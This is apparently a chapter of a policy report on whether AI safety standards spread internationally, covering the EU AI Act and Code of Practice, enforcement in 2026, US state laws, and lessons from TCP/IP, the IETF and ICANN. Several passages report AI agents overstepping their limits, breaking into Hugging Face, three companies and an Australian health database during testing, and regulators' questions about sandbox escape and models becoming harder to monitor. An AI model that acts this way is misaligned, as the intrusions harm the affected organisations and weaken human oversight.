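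The EU's rules are stricter than those in the United States. CSIS's *Toward a Federal Framework* compares them with state bills and finds that they cover more models, risks and kinds of harm than any state law. The difference is smallest on the most important issue, how much risk is acceptable, because the Code lets each developer decide. Companies that applied the Code worldwide would follow a careful procedure but could still set different limits on risk.

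Bradford's fourth condition, that the target cannot move, only partly holds. European consumers stay in Europe, so a developer cannot escape the Act by moving its headquarters. But the Act covers models that companies put on the European market, and American developers already train their models and use them internally in the United States. Siegmann and Anderljung also considered whether customers would keep buying if compliance made a product more expensive or less useful. European customers could switch, but any alternative on the European market, including a Chinese one, would also have to follow the Act.

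### One safety process or two

Developers often treat Europe differently. In 2024, Meta excluded EU companies and residents from the license for its Llama 3.2 image-reading models, and Apple held back its iPhone AI features there. The companies complained about data protection and competition law, not safety testing. Meta launched Muse, an AI agent that carries out tasks for its user, in the United States on 8 September 2026 and announced the European version on 7 December in *Meet Muse* (2026). StartupCafe's *Meta (Facebook) lansează Muse AI în Uniunea Europeană* (2026) reported the three-month gap but gave no reason for it.

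These cases show that a company can vary a product by country at little cost, since it only has to check where the user is. A safety process is harder to vary. Siegmann and Anderljung call this problem "early forking", in which a company has to change something fundamental early in development and then maintain two versions. For a frontier model, the extreme case would be training one model for Europe and another for everyone else, which would be very expensive.

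Security is the hardest part of the Code to follow only in Europe. The weights, the numbers that make up a trained model, are the same whether the user is in Paris or Chicago, and a thief needs only one copy. A developer therefore cannot protect them to a European standard while guarding them less carefully in the United States, unless it offers a different model in Europe. Similarly, if tests for dangerous capabilities show that a model can help someone make a weapon, the developer knows this about the American version too, and would have trouble explaining to a court why it ignored the result.

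Other duties are easy to confine to Europe. A developer can send its safety report only to the AI Office. It can set filters and monitoring by location, although running two sets of safeguards adds work and may create gaps for attackers, who can disguise their location. It can also release the model in the United States first and finish the European paperwork later. American users would then be the first to encounter any problem the extra tests might have found.

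The Brussels effect should therefore be strong for security and testing, but weak for disclosure and release dates. It will not affect a model that the developer keeps out of the European market and uses only to speed up its own research.

### An illustrative calculation

A developer deciding how to respond to European rules has to weigh the sales and fines at stake against the costs of compliance, delay and conflict with its own government. The numbers below are invented.

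Suppose a developer has a worldwide turnover of $50 billion, of which $10 billion comes from the EU. It keeps $4 billion a year from those EU sales after the cost of serving the customers. The largest possible fine is 3 percent of worldwide turnover, or $1.5 billion. The developer expects that ignoring the rules would carry a 20 percent chance of that fine and a 10 percent chance that the Commission shuts it out of the EU market for a year.

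Following the rules costs $100 million a year in staff and outside testers. The extra tests delay new models by two weeks a year, and each week of worldwide delay costs $150 million. Europe accounts for a fifth of that weekly cost. The company also fears that the US government will punish it for cooperating with the EU, for example by canceling contracts. The company estimates a 5 percent chance of this and a cost of $4 billion if it happens.

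| Choice | Expected yearly cost | Total |
|---|---|---|
| Follow the rules and delay new models everywhere | $100M compliance + $300M delay + $200M retaliation | $600M |
| Follow the rules and delay new models only in Europe | $100M compliance + $60M delay + $200M retaliation | $360M |
| Sell in Europe and ignore the rules | $300M fine + $400M lost market | $700M |
| Leave Europe | $4,000M lost profit | $4,000M |

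On these assumptions, the company follows the rules and releases its models later in Europe. This result depends most on whether the company believes the Commission would exclude it from Europe. If it is sure the Commission never would, ignoring the rules costs only $300 million and becomes the cheapest choice. A 2 percent chance of exclusion is enough to reverse this. The fine alone is a weaker threat, because the maximum fine is less than half of what the company earns in Europe each year.

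A higher risk of retaliation can also change the company's decision. If the probability rises from 5 to 14 percent, following the rules costs $720 million, more than the $700 million cost of ignoring them. Even if retaliation were certain, ignoring the rules would still cost $700 million, which is less than the cost of leaving Europe. On the original figures, leaving makes sense only if the company can replace more than nine tenths of its European profit elsewhere. An outright American ban on cooperating with the EU would rule out the first two options.

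The length of the testing delay determines whether developers apply the rule outside Europe. Delaying a release worldwide costs the developer $240 million more than delaying it only in Europe. If the developer can run the tests during its normal preparations, that difference disappears, and the developer has little reason to keep two schedules. Regulators who want their standard to spread should therefore try to make the tests fast, for example by agreeing in advance on which evaluators they will accept.

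### Who signed the EU Code

The European Commission's *The General-Purpose AI Code of Practice* lists 21 companies that signed the whole Code. They include Amazon, Anthropic, Google, IBM, Microsoft and OpenAI, along with European developers such as Mistral AI and Aleph Alpha. No Chinese developer is on the list.

Elon Musk's xAI signed only the safety and security chapter of the EU's code of practice for general-purpose AI, which it announced on 31 July 2025 (Reuters' *Musk's xAI to sign chapter on safety and security* (2025)). It must therefore show in another way that it meets the AI Act's transparency and copyright duties. The choice is somewhat encouraging for safety standards, since xAI accepted the chapter on severe risks, though it rejected the chapters that apply to every general-purpose model.

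Meta refused to sign the EU's AI Code of Practice. Its global affairs chief, Joel Kaplan, said that Europe was "heading down the wrong path on AI" and that the Code created legal uncertainty and went far beyond the Act, according to Euronews' *Meta rebuffs EU's AI Code of Practice* (2025). Meta still has to comply with the Act itself. In October 2026, it released Muse Wonder, a model it considers equal to those of OpenAI and Anthropic. Constantin (2026) reports in *Meta says its new Muse model has reached the AI frontier* that Meta had not said whether it would publish the model's weights. Publishing them would exempt Meta from some documentation duties, unless the model falls into the Act's strictest category.

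Signatures on the Code are better evidence than signatures on a declaration because signatories get benefits that they could lose by breaking the Code. The Commission promises them less paperwork and more legal certainty. Bertuzzi (2025), in *AI developers see EU code of practice confirmed, initial signatories released*, reported that they could also expect lighter scrutiny and smaller fines. Google's choices fit this explanation. It signed the Code, which helps it comply with a law, but not the Paris Declaration, which is not tied to any law.

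### What the Commission has done since August 2026

The Commission first used its new powers on 24 August, three weeks after they began, when it sent formal requests for information to more than 30 companies in the United States, Europe and Asia (Borak 2026, *AI companies get information requests from EU on safety, transparency measures*). Developers of the most advanced models received extra questions about their duties to assess and reduce severe risks. In *Takeaways for GPAI providers from the AI Office's first requests for information*, Mätzler, who represents developers in Europe, describes the Commission's approach before August as very cooperative.

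By 11 September, OpenAI's agents had hacked Hugging Face during testing, and Anthropic's Claude models had broken into the systems of three companies during cybersecurity tests. When a journalist asked that day what the European Commission could do about such incidents, its spokesman Thomas Regnier replied that it was "high time for these providers to get their house in order" and that the Commission could, in extreme cases, restrict, withdraw or recall a model (Cornelißen (2026), in *EU droht KI-Anbietern mit Modell-Rückruf*).

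In October, Euronews' *EU's AI rules face first enforcement test over lab incidents* (2026) reported that the Commission was investigating both companies. *'AI must remain under human direction'* (Constantin, 2026) reports that the companies had already handed over documents voluntarily, but that the AI Office found these insufficient and sent formal requests. Henna Virkkunen, the EU's technology commissioner, said the first round of requests covered security, external evaluation and how developers monitor the use of their models. One question was whether models run in environments they cannot break out of.

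The case may also show how far the Act reaches. Lawyers quoted by Constantin argue that its research exemption puts testing outside the Commission's authority, and both companies' models caused the damage during tests. If the lawyers are right, a developer could comply fully with the Act and still run dangerous experiments in the United States. The Commission would also have more power over a chatbot than over an agent that has already broken into a European company's computers, which seems hard to justify. No court has decided the question.

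In November, the Commission asked both companies for more information on how many incidents there had been, where they had affected the EU, and what the companies had changed in response. According to *The EU AI Act Newsletter #115* (Uuk, 2026), it also asked about reports that new models are becoming harder to monitor. The Commission is now preparing the procedure for fines. Under a draft described in *EU draft lets AI Office restart 5-year fining clock* (Rijo, 2026), each of six investigative steps would restart the five-year period in which the Commission can impose a fine, up to a limit of ten years.

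The public record to early December shows many questions but no fine, restriction or recall. Four months is a short time for a regulator, and a developer that expects a ten-year limit cannot just wait for the investigators to give up. Still, critics doubt that the questions are enough. In November, three AI policy groups, The Future Society, CeSIA and Pour Demain, wrote to EU leaders that the most demanding duties depend on what developers declare about themselves. They want the EU to have the power to check those claims, including how much computing power a developer used and what its evaluations found.

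### Signs of changed behavior

Incident reporting is the clearest sign that the EU rules have changed what developers do. Commission officials said that OpenAI and Anthropic had each told them about the hacking incidents before the public found out, according to Euronext's *EU talks OpenAI Anthropic after rogue AI agent hacks*. At the time, the Commission could not yet fine anyone. The Chinese business outlet Yicai reported in August 2026 that Brando Benifei, who helped steer the Act through the European Parliament, had complained that the EU learned about the OpenAI case from a company blog post. The officials are the better source on what the Commission knew, since Benifei doesn't work there.

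Access to models has depended more on each company's goodwill. In spring 2026, OpenAI gave the Commission access to a new model. Anthropic declined to meet members of the European Parliament about Mythos, reportedly because of the short notice (IAPP's *OpenAI grants European Commission access to new model*). The Commission had held "four to five meetings" with Anthropic by then (The Decoder's *The EU wants to regulate AI but needs OpenAI and Anthropic*). Anthropic had signed the Code a year earlier, but that alone had not secured access. Virkkunen pointed out that access would become mandatory in August (Agence Europe's *40 of 140 staff members of European Commission's AI Office*).

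The Seoul commitments are a longer test of whether companies keep voluntary promises. In May 2024, 16 companies, later 20, promised to publish a safety framework before the Paris summit of February 2025. They also promised to define thresholds for intolerable risk, and not to develop or deploy a model if they could not keep its risks below those thresholds.

Twelve of the 20 companies that made the commitments had published a framework by late 2025. Amazon, Meta and Microsoft published theirs in February 2025, a few weeks after Trump returned to office. They had promised to do so under a US government that supported the commitments, and they followed through even though the new administration had lost interest. This is modest evidence that developers do not need their home government's encouragement to write such a document.

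The documents themselves were weaker. In *Evaluating AI Companies' Frontier Safety Frameworks*, Stelling, Murray and colleagues (2025) scored all twelve frameworks against 65 criteria drawn from risk management in other dangerous industries, and the scores ranged from 8 to 35 percent. Companies generally failed to put a number on the risk they would tolerate or to say when they would pause development, though both were close to the core of what they had promised in Seoul. The criteria are demanding, and low scores may partly reflect how young the field is. But Stelling and colleagues calculated that a company could reach 52 percent just by combining practices other developers already followed.

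Publishing a framework doesn't guarantee that a company will follow it. In August 2025, 60 British parliamentarians accused Google DeepMind of breaking the Seoul commitments because it published details of Gemini 2.5 Pro's safety testing only weeks after releasing the model in March. Google said it was honoring the commitments, and nobody had the authority to settle the dispute.

Companies have not kept their promises to their own government much better. In *Do AI Companies Make Good on Voluntary Commitments to the White House?* (2025), Wang, Huang and colleagues scored 16 companies on the commitments they made to President Biden in 2023. Based on what the companies had disclosed, the average score was 53 percent overall and 17 percent for protecting model weights. So when a company neglects a voluntary foreign standard, the US government's absence is probably not the main reason. Whoever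 sponsors a voluntary standard, companies tend to produce documents more reliably than they make expensive changes.

### American pressure on the EU

The US government has tried to change the rules themselves. In April 2025, while independent experts were still drafting the Code, the US mission to the EU wrote to the Commission objecting to it. After the Commission named the first signatories that August, the administration accused it of forcing American companies to sign, Bertuzzi reported. Later that month, Trump threatened tariffs and limits on chip exports against countries whose digital taxes or regulations he considered unfair to American companies. In December 2025, the US trade representative's office warned that it could restrict European service companies in the United States and named Mistral AI as a possible target.

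Most of these threats concerned European rules on social media, competition and taxes. They matter to AI because trade officials can add complaints about AI rules to an existing list. In April 2026, Helberg of the State Department told an audience in Brussels that EU regulation was pushing American companies away and that Europe was developing a technological lag that "will not be reversible in years", according to Nextgov.

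The EU loosened the AI Act through an amendment known as the Digital Omnibus, which took effect in July 2026. It postponed the rules for stand-alone high-risk systems, such as hiring software, from August 2026 to December 2027, and the rules for AI built into products such as medical devices from August 2027 to August 2028. American officials and European industry both welcomed less regulation. More than 40 European chief executives had asked for a pause in July 2025, and the technical standards that companies needed were late, so it is hard to tell how much of the delay was a concession to Washington.

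The EU did not postpone the Act's duties for frontier models. The Commission received its enforcement powers on the original date and used them within weeks, mostly against American companies. These rules affect American developers most, so if US pressure had been decisive, it should have shown here.

So far, the administration has directed its complaints at the Commission, not at developers. There is no public case of it punishing a company for signing the Code, and its fight with Anthropic earlier in the year was about the military's use of Claude. The calculation's 5 percent chance of retaliation therefore looks reasonable for now, but by giving Anthropic the supply chain label, the administration showed that it can seriously harm a single developer.

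### Foreign standards in state law

American states can require developers to follow standards that the White House rejects. CSIS compared the frontier safety laws of California, New York and Illinois with three other state bills, the EU Code, the Seoul commitments and a proposal by Anthropic. All nine call on companies to write and publish a safety framework, assess their models' risks, and take measures to reduce those risks. Nearly all also call on companies to secure their models against theft.

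A developer that complies with the EU Code has therefore already done much of the work needed to comply with California's and New York's laws, and vice versa. For example, all three set deadlines for reporting serious safety incidents. New York gives developers 72 hours, California 15 days, and the EU Code between two and 15 days depending on the harm. A company with one team handling all three will probably design its reporting process around the shortest deadlines.

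Siegmann and Anderljung expected other governments to copy EU rules, though they thought China was more likely to do so than the United States. The overlap between EU rules and US state laws seems to support this, but the states may not have copied Europe. CSIS describes a "complex coevolution between governments and companies" and finds that the bills that became law mostly mirror what the industry already did. Companies wrote the first safety frameworks and promised more of them in Seoul, and the EU and California later required them.

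State laws leave out some of the duties in international standards. A California bill that Governor Gavin Newsom vetoed in 2024 would have required developers to be able to shut a model down completely. State legislators then dropped that requirement, though the Paris signers later accepted a version of it voluntarily. New York's legislators removed mandatory outside evaluation after fierce opposition, and California's made it optional. Illinois kept it and will require large developers to have an independent audit every year from 2028, which brings the state close to the EU Code on this point.

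California's law also gives international standards a more direct influence, because large developers must explain in their published frameworks how they incorporate "national standards, international standards, and industry-consensus best practices". If ISO or the Paris signers published a good test for biological risk, a large developer in California would have to say publicly what it does about that test. It could decide to do very little, but the state could fine it for breaking any promise it published.

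Congress could close this route by overriding the state laws, as Trump wants. That may be harder to do without replacing them, because Democrats won both chambers in the November 2026 midterms. Uuk cites a *Financial Times* report that von der Leyen sees the new Congress as a chance to discuss global AI governance, though she expects this to take time.

### Cheap talk and binding rules

Economists call a statement *cheap talk* when it takes nothing to make and nobody can hold the speaker to it. Much of what developers have signed is cheap talk. The Seoul signatories published something, which was the easiest of their promises, but most avoided the hardest, which was to say when they would stop. The three big American developers that signed in Paris agreed to support outside evaluation only "where appropriate".

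Voluntary standards can later become binding. AI developers' safety frameworks were voluntary in 2024. Since August 2025, the EU has required developers of the most advanced models to assess and reduce severe risks, and those that signed its Code of Practice must have a framework. Since January 2026, California law has required large developers to follow their own frameworks. Companies can also write a standard into a contract. For example, a bank buying an AI service could then refuse to pay if the developer skips a promised test. European companies that build products on another company's model can already complain about the developer to the AI Office, through a channel that the Commission opened in August.

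This reply is persuasive about procedures, which now have a clear path from promise to law, but that path has not yet worked for limits. No legislature has turned the Seoul promise to stop into a numerical limit, and the companies that wrote the promises helped shape the laws that followed. A developer that accepts a common limit also loses sales unless its competitors accept it too.

The evidence so far suggests that American developers will follow a foreign safety standard despite their government's disapproval if access to a market they need depends on it. They have signed the Code, reported incidents to Brussels and answered its questions. Developers can't easily limit security and testing to one country, so users elsewhere probably benefit too. Developers are much less likely to accept a standard that delays their models worldwide or limits what they do in their own laboratories. Most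 would obey a direct American order to stop cooperating.

This conclusion depends heavily on the EU, which has both a large market and an AI law. Canada, Norway and Japan signed the Paris Declaration but have no comparable power over frontier developers. They could gain some by requiring an EU-style safety report from any developer that wants a government contract. Developers already write these reports, so the requirement would add almost no work, and it would give those governments a reason to train people who can understand the reports.

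## Internet standards made with little government control

A government can require its own agencies to buy products that follow a standard and still fail to establish that standard. In 1988, the US Department of Commerce ordered federal agencies to buy computers that used Open Systems Interconnection (OSI), a family of rules (protocols) for how machines exchange data. The order was "compulsory and binding" from August 1990, according to *GOSIP Overview*, a guide to the order. The government had dropped the order by January 1996, according to *Data Communications Strategy* (Mulvenna and Boland, 1996), and a rival set of protocols called TCP/IP, which still carries the internet's traffic, had won.

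Engineers wrote TCP/IP without a treaty or a vote by governments, and governments have argued ever since about who should control the internet.

### Why TCP/IP beat OSI

In 1977, British representatives at ISO proposed common network standards, with American and French support. They wanted computers from different makers to work together, which would also weaken IBM and the telephone monopolies. According to the historian Andrew Russell's *OSI* in IEEE Spectrum, the project gained the support of large computer companies, governments on three continents, and the US Defense Department, which had paid for TCP/IP.

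ISO let any interested party take part, and Russell thinks this openness was OSI's fatal flaw. IBM's representatives steered the discussions to suit IBM's business. Computer engineers wanted to send each packet of data separately, while telephone engineers wanted to set up a connection first, so the committees included both designs, which made the standards more complicated. Delegates even argued over the difference between "will comply" and "should comply". Companies that made networking equipment then had to buy the finished standards from ISO on paper, one copy at a time.

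The TCP/IP engineers were a much smaller group, mostly contractors for ARPA, the Defense Department's research agency. According to the Internet Hall of Fame (2015), they built prototypes, tested them continuously and revised the design. Anyone could use the results for free. TCP/IP also had users years before OSI did, which the internet engineer Noel Chiappa considers "a Big Deal" (Chiappa (2013), in *OSI*). People join a network to reach others, so each new user made TCP/IP more attractive to the next.

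The US government funded TCP/IP but ordered its agencies to buy products that used the rival standards, so TCP/IP's success was not a victory of engineers over governments. Mulvenna and Boland, who worked for NIST, list four causes of TCP/IP's growth. American public money paid for three of them: the original research, adding TCP/IP to a popular version of the Unix operating system, and a national network for universities. The fourth was the computer maker Sun's decision to include TCP/IP in its own system. In 1983, ARPA also forced its contractors to switch to TCP/IP if they wanted to stay connected.

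Open participation also mattered less than the internet's reputation suggests. *A revolution in Internet point-of-view* (Crocker, 2026) quotes a summary of Russell's argument that OSI's process was in some ways more open than the internet's, because the internet's designers had to satisfy only one customer, the Defense Department. The internet was open in a more practical way, since people who had no say in the design could still run the software and report what broke.

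Governments writing AI standards could copy this by giving away working tests. The British institute already does so with Inspect, the evaluation software that the evaluation network used in its first joint tests. Anyone can download it for free, whereas ISO sells most of its standards. But someone has to keep funding such software, as ARPA funded TCP/IP, and the United States government is no longer the obvious candidate.

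### How the engineers decide

The Internet Engineering Task Force (IETF) has maintained the internet's main protocols since 1986. Anyone can join its mailing lists and meetings. *HTTP Cookies*, a 2001 history of one of the IETF's standards, explains that participants speak for themselves and do not represent a country. The US government has therefore never had a vote in the IETF, and neither has any company.

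An engineer who wants a new standard posts a draft. A working group may adopt it, and its members then revise it, mostly by email. After a last call for comments from the whole IETF, a steering group of experienced engineers decides whether to publish it. The finished document is called an RFC, short for "request for comments", and nobody has to follow it.

The engineers' motto, "rough consensus and running code", comes from a 1992 talk by David Clark. Resnick (2014) explains in *On Consensus* that the chair of a group may ask people to hum for or against a proposal to get a sense of the room, but the hum doesn't decide the outcome. Rough consensus depends on whether the group has properly considered each technical objection, even if it then decides to live with the problem. Five people in favor and a hundred against can still amount to rough consensus if the hundred offer no argument that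 the group has not already answered. A company therefore gains little by sending fifty employees to a meeting.

The weak point is that the chair has to judge whether an objection has been answered. Slides from the IETF meeting in Vienna in July 2026 list five appeals in two months about the group that maintains TLS, the protocol that encrypts most web traffic. The cryptographer Daniel J. Bernstein separately challenged a declaration of consensus on a draft that would let connections use a new quantum-resistant method without an older one as backup. He has accused the NSA of pushing for this. Whether or not he is right, an agency without a vote can influence a standard through its budget and contractors.

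This way of working has also become slow. In *Characterising the IETF Through the Lens of RFC Deployment*, McQuistin, Karan and colleagues (2021) found that the median time from first draft to publication rose from 469 days in 2001 to 1,170 in 2020. The 2020 median is about as long as Europe took to produce its first formal standard under the AI Act.

### Who writes the documents

McQuistin and colleagues also counted who wrote the RFCs published each year, using the locations and employers that authors had given.

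| Share of RFC authors | 2001 | 2020 |
|---|---|---|
| North America | 75% | 44% |
| Europe | 17% | 40% |
| Asia | 6% | 14% |
| Universities and research institutes | 8.1% | 13.6% |
| Ten largest employers combined | 25.6% | 35.4% |

The American equipment maker Cisco employed more authors than any other organization in every year studied, with about 12 percent in 2020. China's Huawei had 7.1 percent and Google 3.8 percent. Africa and South America had about half a percent each. IETF's *Internet-Draft and RFC statistics* lists 30 percent of authors under the United States and 26 percent under China, but the country is unknown for 42 percent, and an author can count toward more than one country.

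In a 2025 survey by the IETF, 53 percent of participants came from business and 8 percent from government. The organizers acknowledge that it "remains a challenge" to reconcile the presence of so many corporate employees with the principle that everyone takes part as an individual. *Two Decades of IETF Affiliations* (Zhang, McQuistin and colleagues, 2025) found that fewer people now take part, while the concentration among organizations has stayed roughly the same.

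American companies have had the most influence over internet standards when they controlled the products that would use them. Google began testing QUIC, a faster way to load web pages, in the early 2010s. It owned the Chrome browser and some of the world's busiest websites, so it could try QUIC on millions of users without asking anyone. By the time the IETF took up QUIC, Google had more data on it than any critic. IETF engineers still changed the design substantially before publishing it in 2021. A frontier developer would have a similar advantage in a committee on AI testing, since only its staff can experiment on its unreleased models.

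The US government has at times made it harder for American companies to take part in standards work. After it restricted trade with Huawei in 2019, some American engineers were unsure whether they could legally discuss technical details with Huawei's staff in standards committees. The Commerce Department changed the rule in June 2020 to allow such discussions, because the uncertainty was reducing American companies' influence. Work on AI standards could face the same problem if the government restricts what developers may tell foreigners about their models.

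In 2000, the IETF refused a request, mainly from governments, to build a way for police to tap communications into the internet's protocols. It refused partly because wiretapping laws differ so much between countries that a body with authority in one country should deal with them (IETF, 2000). Governments got much of what they wanted anyway. American regulators later ordered broadband companies to support wiretaps, and Cisco published its own design for doing so.

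### The Dubai conference

In December 2012, governments tried to revise the International Telecommunication Regulations, a 1988 treaty on how telephone networks in different countries work together. The International Telecommunication Union (ITU), the UN agency for telecommunications, held the conference in Dubai. Delegates came from 151 countries, which had submitted 1,275 proposals, according to ITU's *Conference concludes in Dubai*.

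Many of the proposals covered routine subjects such as mobile roaming and fraud, but Pepper and Sharp, who worked for Cisco, also list proposals on naming, addressing and the internet itself. Russia and several Arab states wanted to give governments equal rights to manage the internet, including its names and numbers, but withdrew the proposal during the conference. European telephone companies had campaigned for a rule that would make senders of internet traffic pay for its delivery, which would have been expensive for companies like Google.

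The final text was much milder. It had short articles on spam and network security, and delegates attached a non-binding resolution on the ITU's role in the internet. Governments still disagreed about the treaty's scope, and some thought its definition of telecommunication was broad enough to include online communication (Digital Watch's *International telecommunication regulations (WCIT-12)*). The American ambassador, Terry Kramer, said the United States could not sign the text in its current form (eWeek's *WCIT Treaty Talks End in Dubai With Walkout of U.S., Allies*). The British delegation wanted new regulations, but "not at any cost" (EDRi's *WCIT*).

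The talks broke down over a clause on countries' right of access to international networks. Countries under American sanctions had complained of losing access to online services, and the majority voted to adopt it. Of the 144 delegations entitled to sign, 89 did, according to Intellectual Property Watch's *WCIT Split After Split Vote on Internet Governance Resolution* (2012). The 55 that did not included the United States, the EU countries and Japan, but also Kenya, Costa Rica and Colombia.

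The treaty took effect in January 2015 and changed very little. Countries that refused it could keep following the 1988 version, and network operators continued to exchange internet traffic under private contracts. EDRi, a European digital rights group, had said soon after the conference that the treaty was unlikely to make a practical difference. ITU members have since failed to agree on whether to revise it again.

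A large majority of governments can therefore sign a text and achieve almost nothing if the countries and companies that run the technology stay out. This is discouraging for the Paris Declaration, but its signers are better placed than the majority in Dubai. Seven of the nine governments on the Dutch list (Canada, Finland, France, Japan, the Netherlands, Norway and the United Kingdom) joined the United States in refusing the Dubai treaty. All seven signed the Paris Declaration without the United States, as did three of the largest American developers. The United States prevailed in Dubai partly because its allies and companies agreed with it, and it can no longer count on the support of either on AI safety.

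### Washington gives up its oversight of internet names

The US government did have one formal power over the internet. From 1998, ICANN, a private nonprofit in California, coordinated domain names and numerical addresses, partly under a contract with the Commerce Department. The department had to approve changes to the root zone, the master list of top-level domains such as .com and .fr. In principle, it could have refused to update another country's domain.

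Officials had planned from the start to give up this power, but successive governments kept renewing the contract. In June 2013, Edward Snowden, a former NSA contractor, revealed how extensively the agency was monitoring internet traffic. That October, the leaders of ICANN, the IETF and several other internet organizations warned that surveillance was damaging users' trust and asked for faster progress toward global oversight. In March 2014, the Commerce Department announced that it would transfer its role to a global community of companies, engineers, civil society and governments. It said it would not accept any plan that put governments or an intergovernmental body in charge.

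The department's telecommunications agency, NTIA, presented the decision as the end of a long process. CircleID's *NTIA to Allow IANA Functions Contract to Expire October 1* (2016) quotes its claim that three administrations had supported the change. Snowden's disclosures more likely explain the timing than the policy. The engineers had also worried for years about who would be in control. Brian Carpenter recalls early discussions in which they feared an ITU takeover but did not want the US government to keep control either (Carpenter (2016), in *contract has expired, transition arrangements are now in effect*).

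The negotiations took more than two years. ICANN changed its bylaws to let representatives of its users and member groups remove its board, which replaced some of the accountability the contract had provided. It also ran a 90-day test of a root zone system that worked without American approval, which NTIA (2016) described as the only technical change. Some members of Congress called the plan a giveaway to authoritarian governments, and four states sued to stop it. A federal court in Texas refused to intervene, and the contract expired on 1 October 2016 (Strickling (2016), in *Statement of Assistant Secretary Strickling on IANA Functions Contract*).

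The feared takeover has not happened. In February 2022, days after Russia began its full-scale invasion, Ukraine asked ICANN to shut down Russia's top-level domains. ICANN refused, saying that its job was to keep the internet working and that it had no power to impose sanctions. ICANN would have had more trouble convincing Russia or anyone else that it was neutral if the US government had still been approving changes to the list of top-level domains.

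An international body can therefore grow stronger after its home government gives up control, but ICANN's case in 2016 was unusual. The Commerce Department set conditions, waited until ICANN had met them, and handed over a system that already worked. The United States also kept its seat on ICANN's advisory committee of governments. By contrast, it declined to join the Paris Declaration, whose signers have yet to build a working system. The evaluation network is a closer parallel to ICANN, because the United States founded it, gave up the lead and stayed on as a member.

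ICANN also remains subject to American law because it is based in California. Even the IETF has to consider the policies of the countries where it meets. In 2025, concerns about entering the United States led its administrators to review plans for a November 2026 meeting in San Francisco, but they decided to go ahead (IETF LLC (2025)).

### Standards that enforce themselves

The internet's record is a poor guide to AI safety in one important respect. A company that ignores TCP/IP cuts itself off from its customers, so nobody has to punish it. Game theorists call this a coordination problem, as distinct from a prisoner's dilemma, in which each side does better by breaking an agreement whatever the other side does.

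The table compares the two for a pair of competing companies. The numbers are invented and represent how well each company does.

| | Connection standard | Safety limit |
|---|---|---|
| Both follow it | 3 each | 3 each |
| Only one follows it | 0 for the follower, 1 for the other | 0 for the follower, 4 for the other |
| Neither follows it | 1 each | 1 each |

The columns differ only in what a company gets by breaking the rule while its competitor follows it. With the connection standard, it gets 1, compared with 3 for following the rule too. Once both companies follow it, neither wants to stop, which is why TCP/IP's early users mattered so much. With the safety limit, the company gets 4, for example by releasing a model first. It also does better by breaking the rule if its competitor does (1 instead of 0). Both companies therefore break the rule and get 1, although each would have gotten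 3 if both had followed it.

A penalty greater than 1 for breaking the limit makes following it the better choice for a company in both cases. A regulator with power over both companies can impose that penalty, and so can a large enough market, as the EU is trying to do. Companies that deal with each other for years may also cooperate without a regulator, since each can threaten to abandon the limit if the other does. But they need a way to detect cheating, and the Paris signers have not agreed on a verification procedure.

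The internet's engineers have had the same trouble when a standard costs its followers money. Their 1997 specification for cookies, the small files that websites store on a visitor's computer, required browsers to block most cookies from outside companies, such as advertising networks, by default. Netscape and Microsoft, which made the leading browsers, ignored that part, and in 2011 the IETF replaced the specification with one that left the choice to browser makers. Apple, which earns little from advertising on websites, has since blocked these cookies completely, while Google, which earns most of its money from advertising, dropped its plan to do the same in Chrome.

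Attackers often flood websites with traffic that carries forged sender addresses. Since 2000, the IETF has recommended that network operators filter out such traffic before it leaves their networks. Operators pay for the filters, but the benefit goes to people on other networks. Two decades later, researchers still found many networks that did not filter.

Some parts of an AI standard work more like TCP/IP. A common report format or shared test settings become more useful as more governments accept them, so developers may well adopt these without pressure. A limit on which models developers may release is closer to the cookie rule, because the companies it is meant to restrain are likely to be the ones that would lose most by following it.

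## Who has the standing to set AI safety standards?

Nobody can opt out of another country's decision about how dangerous an AI model may be, whereas people who disliked the OSI networking standards could use TCP/IP instead. On 23 September 2026, the Australian prime minister said that one of OpenAI's agents had got into a government database of health statistics, according to the Center on International Cooperation. Australians do not elect the politicians who could give OpenAI orders. If a few governments and companies set a limit on such risks, everyone outside the group can fairly ask why they should accept it.

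### Participation, procedure and results

Political scientists usually give three answers. Fritz Scharpf distinguished *input* legitimacy, which comes from taking part in a decision, from *output* legitimacy, which comes from good results. A voter may accept a tax she opposed because she had a vote, and most people accept an engineer's calculations for a bridge because bridges rarely fall down. Vivien Schmidt added *throughput* legitimacy, which comes from a procedure in which the people deciding work in the open, give reasons and answer for their mistakes, as when a defendant accepts a verdict because the trial was fair.

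An institution that lacks one source of legitimacy can make up for it with another. Voters do not choose central bankers, but many accept their decisions because elected governments wrote their mandate and prices have usually stayed fairly stable. The writers of AI safety standards cannot yet point to results like these, because few people notice when a test prevents a disaster or an overly strict limit delays a useful medicine. For now, outsiders have to judge a standard mostly by who wrote it and how.

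### Six principles from trade law

Trade law offers a more practical checklist. The World Trade Organization's Agreement on Technical Barriers to Trade obliges governments to base their regulations on international standards, though it leaves them some choice over which standard and how to use it, as Wijkström and McDaniels (2013), in *International Standards and the WTO TBT Agreement*, explain. The agreement does not list the bodies whose standards count as international. In November 2000, the WTO committee that oversees it adopted six principles for writing them:

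- **Transparency:** anyone interested can see the drafts and the final text, and has time to comment.
- **Openness:** bodies from every WTO member can take part on equal terms at every stage.
- **Impartiality and consensus:** the process favors no supplier, country or region, and the participants try to reconcile objections.
- **Effectiveness and relevance:** the standard meets real regulatory and market needs and keeps up with science.
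- **Coherence:** standards bodies avoid duplicating or contradicting each other's work.
- **Development dimension:** developing countries get help to take part in practice.

Weiss (2016) concludes that how a standard is developed, not the name of the body that wrote it, determines whether it is international. He was writing for ASTM, an American standards organization that benefits from this interpretation because it sells its standards worldwide but does not give each country a vote. Still, WTO appeal judges took a similar approach in 2012. Mexico had argued that American rules on "dolphin-safe" tuna labels should follow the definition in a regional conservation agreement. The judges ruled that this definition was not an international standard because new countries could join the agreement only by invitation.

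A government is unlikely to lose a WTO case over AI standards soon. The WTO's Agreement on Technical Barriers to Trade covers goods, and a model that customers use over the internet may count as a service. The appeal body has also been unable to hear cases since 2019, because the United States blocked the appointment of new judges. But the WTO's principles for international standards are a useful test because its members, including the United States, agreed on them long before the debate over frontier AI.

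### How five processes compare

The ratings in this table are judgments based on what each process had produced by early December 2026.

| Principle | Paris Declaration | EU Code of Practice | ISO/IEC committee on AI | INCITS | World AI Cooperation Organization |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Transparency | Low | High | Medium | Medium | Unclear |
| Openness | Low | Medium | High | Low | High |
| Impartiality and consensus | Low | Medium | Medium | Medium | Unclear |
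| Effectiveness and relevance | Low | High | Low | Unclear | Unclear |
| Coherence | Medium | Medium | High | High | Low |
| Development dimension | Low | Low | Medium | Low | High |

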